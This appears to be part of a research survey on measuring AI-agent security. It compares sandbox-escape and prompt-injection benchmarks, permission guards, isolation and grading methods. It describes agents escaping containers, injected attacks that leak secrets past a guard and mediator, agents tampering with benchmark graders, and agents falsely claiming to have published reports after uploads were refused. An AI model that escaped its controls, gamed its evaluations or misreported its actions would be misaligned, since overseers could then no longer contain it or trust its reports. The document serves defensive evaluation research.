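*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which gives an agent a shell inside a container with a planted weakness, such as a misconfiguration, an excessive privilege or a kernel flaw. The agent has to retrieve a hidden string from an outer sandbox that has no known flaws. Models were able to find and exploit the planted weaknesses. Since every container is breakable by design, the score measures a model's skill at escaping. A researcher could test the same model against different boundaries, but some of the planted flaws wouldn't exist in a microVM, so it would pass without facing a comparable attack.

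RedCode (2024), according to Rashidi, has more than 4,000 test cases in Python and Bash and measures whether an agent will run or write risky code. The 19 models in the original study refused risky operating-system actions more readily than they refused code with subtle bugs. These results show what the models were willing to do, but a sandbox matters only after an agent acts.

AgentDojo reports how many harmless tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Researchers can use it to test a permission system by placing one between the model and the simulated tools, but they can't use it to test a microVM because the benchmark never runs a hostile program on a real kernel.

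*Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which adds limits on network access, files and privileges to an existing coding benchmark. The operating system enforces these limits on every process the agent starts.

| Benchmark | What it varies | What it scores | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench | The model and the planted weakness | Whether the agent gets out of the container | A model's skill at escaping |
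| RedCode | The model and the risky task | Whether the agent runs or writes risky code | A model's willingness |
| AgentDojo | The model, the planted text and the defence | Tasks completed and attacks that succeed | A model, or a permission system around it |
| Boundary-Bench | The limits on the agent's environment | Task success and cost | What isolation costs, but not how well it resists attack |

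OverEager-Bench and TOCTOU-Bench, which measure unrequested actions and plans that rely on outdated information, also start from what a model chooses to do.

### Three factors behind one rate

An attack causes harm only if the agent attempts the harmful action, the rules permit it, and the boundary fails to contain it. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(permitted | attempt) × P(boundary fails | attempt and permitted)

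where "|" means "given". Two papers may each report an "attack success rate" and be measuring different parts of this product.

Suppose a model attempts the harmful action in 20% of attacks, the rules permit 10% of those attempts, and the boundary fails to contain 5% of the permitted ones. Then 0.1% of attacks cause harm. A researcher who tests the rules alone and forces every attempt would report 10%. Testing the same rules with the live model would give 2%, and with a more resistant model that attempts only 1% of attacks, 0.1%. A sandbox test that starts with hostile code already running would give 5%. These four test results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different quantities, even though the first three describe the same set of rules.

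Published attack success rates on AgentDojo vary widely even before researchers add the defence they are testing. In *AgentDojo* (2024), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time. In the FORGE study, which used the same model with a simple built-in defence, the rate was 14.1%. A defence that lowers the rate to 1% therefore stops a much larger share of attacks in the AgentDojo test than in the FORGE one.

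The attack success rate can also be low because a model is not very capable. In the 2024 results, attacks on Command-R+ succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model completed only a quarter of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Newer models can make it hard to measure what a defence contributes, as in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a permission gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models. None of the 20 attacks in each test succeeded even without the gateway. Adding it reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The gateway also blocked seven tool calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf, a benefit that the attack success rate doesn't capture because it was already zero without the gateway.

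*Bounded Agents* avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This works only for attacks that the benchmark defines as a tool call, which reduced the number of cases from 949 to 609. Even without a defence, some inserted calls failed because the agent hadn't yet gathered the data they needed. This method tests enforcement well, but it can't measure how often a real model would cause harm.

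Multiplying factors from different papers works only if the boundary is tested on the actions that the rules let through, which aren't a random sample. For example, if the rules and the firewall both trust the same website, an upload to that site gets past both.

### Two direct comparisons

Since Rashidi's survey, two studies have tested permissions and isolation on the same attacks.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents ZTAC, a macOS prototype that sandboxes the agent so it can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker, a separate program that approves or refuses each request. The broker identifies the file, program or address a request will actually affect before applying the rules. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox built from the same rules. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against this design and simpler ones, checking each time for changed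 files or leaked secrets.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Attacks held for a reviewer | Single operations completed, of 46 | Longer workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without the sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

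The command sandbox stopped ten attacks that the allowlist had missed. It stopped none of the eight that planted a file for another program to run later, because that program ran outside the sandbox. ZTAC did far better against attacks but completed only four of the seven workflows. It doesn't let programs start other programs, which many build tools need to do.

Counting the 14 attacks held for review as contained assumes that the reviewer refuses them. If reviewers approved dangerous requests as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 12 of the 14 would go ahead. ZTAC's reviewers might do better because its prompts show the real target of each request, but Commey didn't test any reviewers.

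These counts also depend on which attacks he wrote. Ten of the 74 bypass the broker and act directly from the agent's process, and removing the sandbox around the agent let only those ten succeed. If he had written 20 such attacks, that sandbox would probably have looked twice as valuable. The study is better evidence of which kinds of attack each control stops than of how valuable each control is overall.

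Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one at a time. Two of them protect against a directory being swapped while the broker is using it. Removing either one alone let no additional attack succeed, but removing both let the swap work in all ten trials. Testing only single removals would therefore have made both defences look unnecessary. Commey did not test isolation alone, so his results can't show what the command sandbox would achieve without the allowlist.

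Singh and Srinivasa did include that configuration in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Their guard, a permission check, examines each tool call before the harness carries it out. Their sandbox has no network access and makes protected files read-only. When they combined the two, a mediator program on the host sent the network requests that the guard had approved. They ran a small set of tasks and then a larger one, running each task twice.

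| Configuration | Harmful runs, small set (of 14) | Harmful runs, larger set (of 36) | Harmless runs completed, small set (of 8) | Harmless runs completed, larger set (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Guard only | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Both, with a mediator that looks for secrets | 0 | 2 | 8 | 24 |

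More harm occurred with the guard and sandbox together than with the sandbox alone. The guard checked where a request was going but not what it contained, so it approved requests that carried a secret to a permitted service. The sandbox would have blocked these requests, but the mediator sent them from outside the sandbox. Without the mediator, the agent couldn't upload anything, and half of the harmless runs in the larger set failed. Multiplying the two controls' separate results would have predicted no harm for the combination, because the sandbox alone had none.

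The last row shows the results when the mediator also refused any request that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. In the larger set, one attack still succeeded both times by sending the secret's value without the rest of its line.

The researchers used one local model, attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, and a guard they wrote themselves. In the sandbox configurations, the harness also refused some calls before they reached the sandbox, so "sandbox only" didn't test isolation alone. A follow-up with existing tools, SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox, produced the same pattern. The mediator restored the harmless uploads but also delivered the secret in both runs of one attack.

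### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would use the same tasks, model, attacks and product settings with neither control, with isolation only, with permissions only, and with both. It would report how much useful work each configuration allows and what it costs. It would also include any extra component needed to make the combination usable, because one such component, the mediator, changed the result in Singh and Srinivasa's study.

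For a fair comparison, the attacker must adapt to each configuration and have the same budget for each. A fixed set of attacks favours whichever defence its author didn't have in mind. Chen and Lin's method of finding commands that get past denylists could supply some of the attacks on permission rules. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest setting a spending limit, such as $10,000, and recording whether an agent told to cheat can break a test environment within that limit. The same approach would work for a defence, although surviving a $10,000 attack doesn't guarantee surviving a more expensive one.

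The figures below are invented to show how to read such a test. Each configuration is tested against 200 fixed attacks, then 200 from an attacker who has studied it. The agent also attempts 100 harmless tasks under each configuration.

| Configuration (invented data) | Harm, fixed attacks | Harm, adaptive attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Approval prompts per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
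| Neither | 80 (40%) | 90 (45%) | 90 | 0 |
| Isolation only | 24 (12%) | 30 (15%) | 84 | 0.1 |
| Permissions only | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 78 | 0.6 |
| Both | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) | 74 | 0.7 |

The results on the fixed attacks are too uncertain to rank permissions and isolation. Permissions did better by two percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about four points in favour of isolation to eight in favour of permissions. The adaptive attacker caused harm twice as often with permissions alone as with isolation alone, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

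The four configurations also show whether the controls fail on the same attacks. In the invented results for the fixed attacks, isolation alone reduces harm from 40% of attacks to 12%, and permissions alone reduce it to 10%, leaving 30% and 25% of the original harm. If the two failed independently, using both would leave 7.5% of the original harm, or harm in 3% of attacks. The invented result is 6%, so attacks get past both controls more often than independent failures would predict.

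Suppose the developer already uses isolation and is considering adding permissions. Against the adaptive attacker, harm falls from 15% to 11%, but the interval for that reduction includes zero. She would also lose ten of every 100 harmless tasks and see more prompts. This test gives her little reason to add permissions, though a larger test might give her more.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Under that rule, thousands of runs against fixed attacks can't support a claim about an attacker who adapts.

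### What zero successes can show

Several of these studies report that no attack succeeded. As with repeated race attempts, n independent attempts with a success rate of q all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest q that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result is a 95% upper bound on the true rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

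| Successful attacks | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 0 of 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 0 of 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 0 of 36 | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When Commey removed only one of ZTAC's two protections against directory swaps, none of ten attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of 26%. The aiAuthZ result of zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a rate of 14%. Even zero in 300 is consistent with a rate of about 1%, and at that rate an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

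Repeating the same attack doesn't give an independent trial. Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox had no harmful runs in 14, but those runs were seven attacks run twice each. If the second run of each attack adds no information, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs rises from 19% to 35%. Only seven of the 14 runs without any control caused harm, so the sandbox may have had nothing to stop in many of its runs. The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and attackers can choose other kinds.

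Some trials provide no evidence either way, such as a race test in which the attack misses the race window. If an attack fails 100 times but the file changed inside the window in only three of those attempts, the result should count as zero successes in three, which gives an upper bound of 63% on the attack's success rate. Counting all 100 attempts would misleadingly lower that bound to 3%. Race tests therefore need an "indeterminate" result, as in Naeem and Henry's Chronos. Andronchik and Lokhmakov apply a similar rule to sandboxes and never count an inconclusive check as a pass or a fail.

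The same problem arises when a defence breaks down during a test. In the SafeAgents and OpenShell follow-up, 12 of the 60 attacked runs had no valid result because the guard's judging model did not return a readable verdict. A later replay suggested that the model had reached its output limit. With SafeAgents alone, four of the eight valid runs were harmful. Counting the four invalid runs as safe would give a harmful rate of 33%, and counting them as harmful would give 67%. Singh and Srinivasa left the invalid runs unscored and reported the upper limits, so readers can see how much the missing results could affect the rate.

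### Keeping the agent out of the scoring

An agent that is good at breaking boundaries may attack the test itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment has to be more secure than the target, or cheating may be easier than doing the task. They cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in some benchmarks, including the widely used coding benchmark SWE-bench, for instance by changing configuration files that affected the test results.

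A stronger sandbox doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its benchmark score if the agent is allowed to access the files that determine it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) explains that such attacks use access the benchmark grants, since the grader runs where the agent worked or relies on something the agent wrote. Its remedy, SplitBench, separates grading from the agent's environment.

In a four-way comparison, this weakness could also bias the result. An agent with no controls might tamper with the grader and get credit for tasks it hadn't done. A sandbox that prevented the tampering would then appear to make the agent less capable. The tester can avoid this by copying the finished files to a separate machine and grading them there.

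Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend hiding canaries among the answers and scoring files. These are random strings that an honest agent has no reason to read, so if one turns up in the agent's output, the score can't be trusted. They advise repeating each task, because agents behave differently from run to run, and reporting the worst result and the spread as well as the average. They want the tester to record the agent's file access, tool use and generated code from outside the agent's environment.

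The agent's own account of what happened isn't reliable. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the mediator refused four uploads, and each time the agent claimed to have published its report. The researchers instead scored harm from the data that their test servers received and from changes to files, but this missed some leaks. In a small test with encoded secrets, their scoring program found harm in two of six attacked runs that used the guard alone, and further decoding of the saved data raised the count to four. They could correct the figure only because they had kept the original records, which they have not yet made public.
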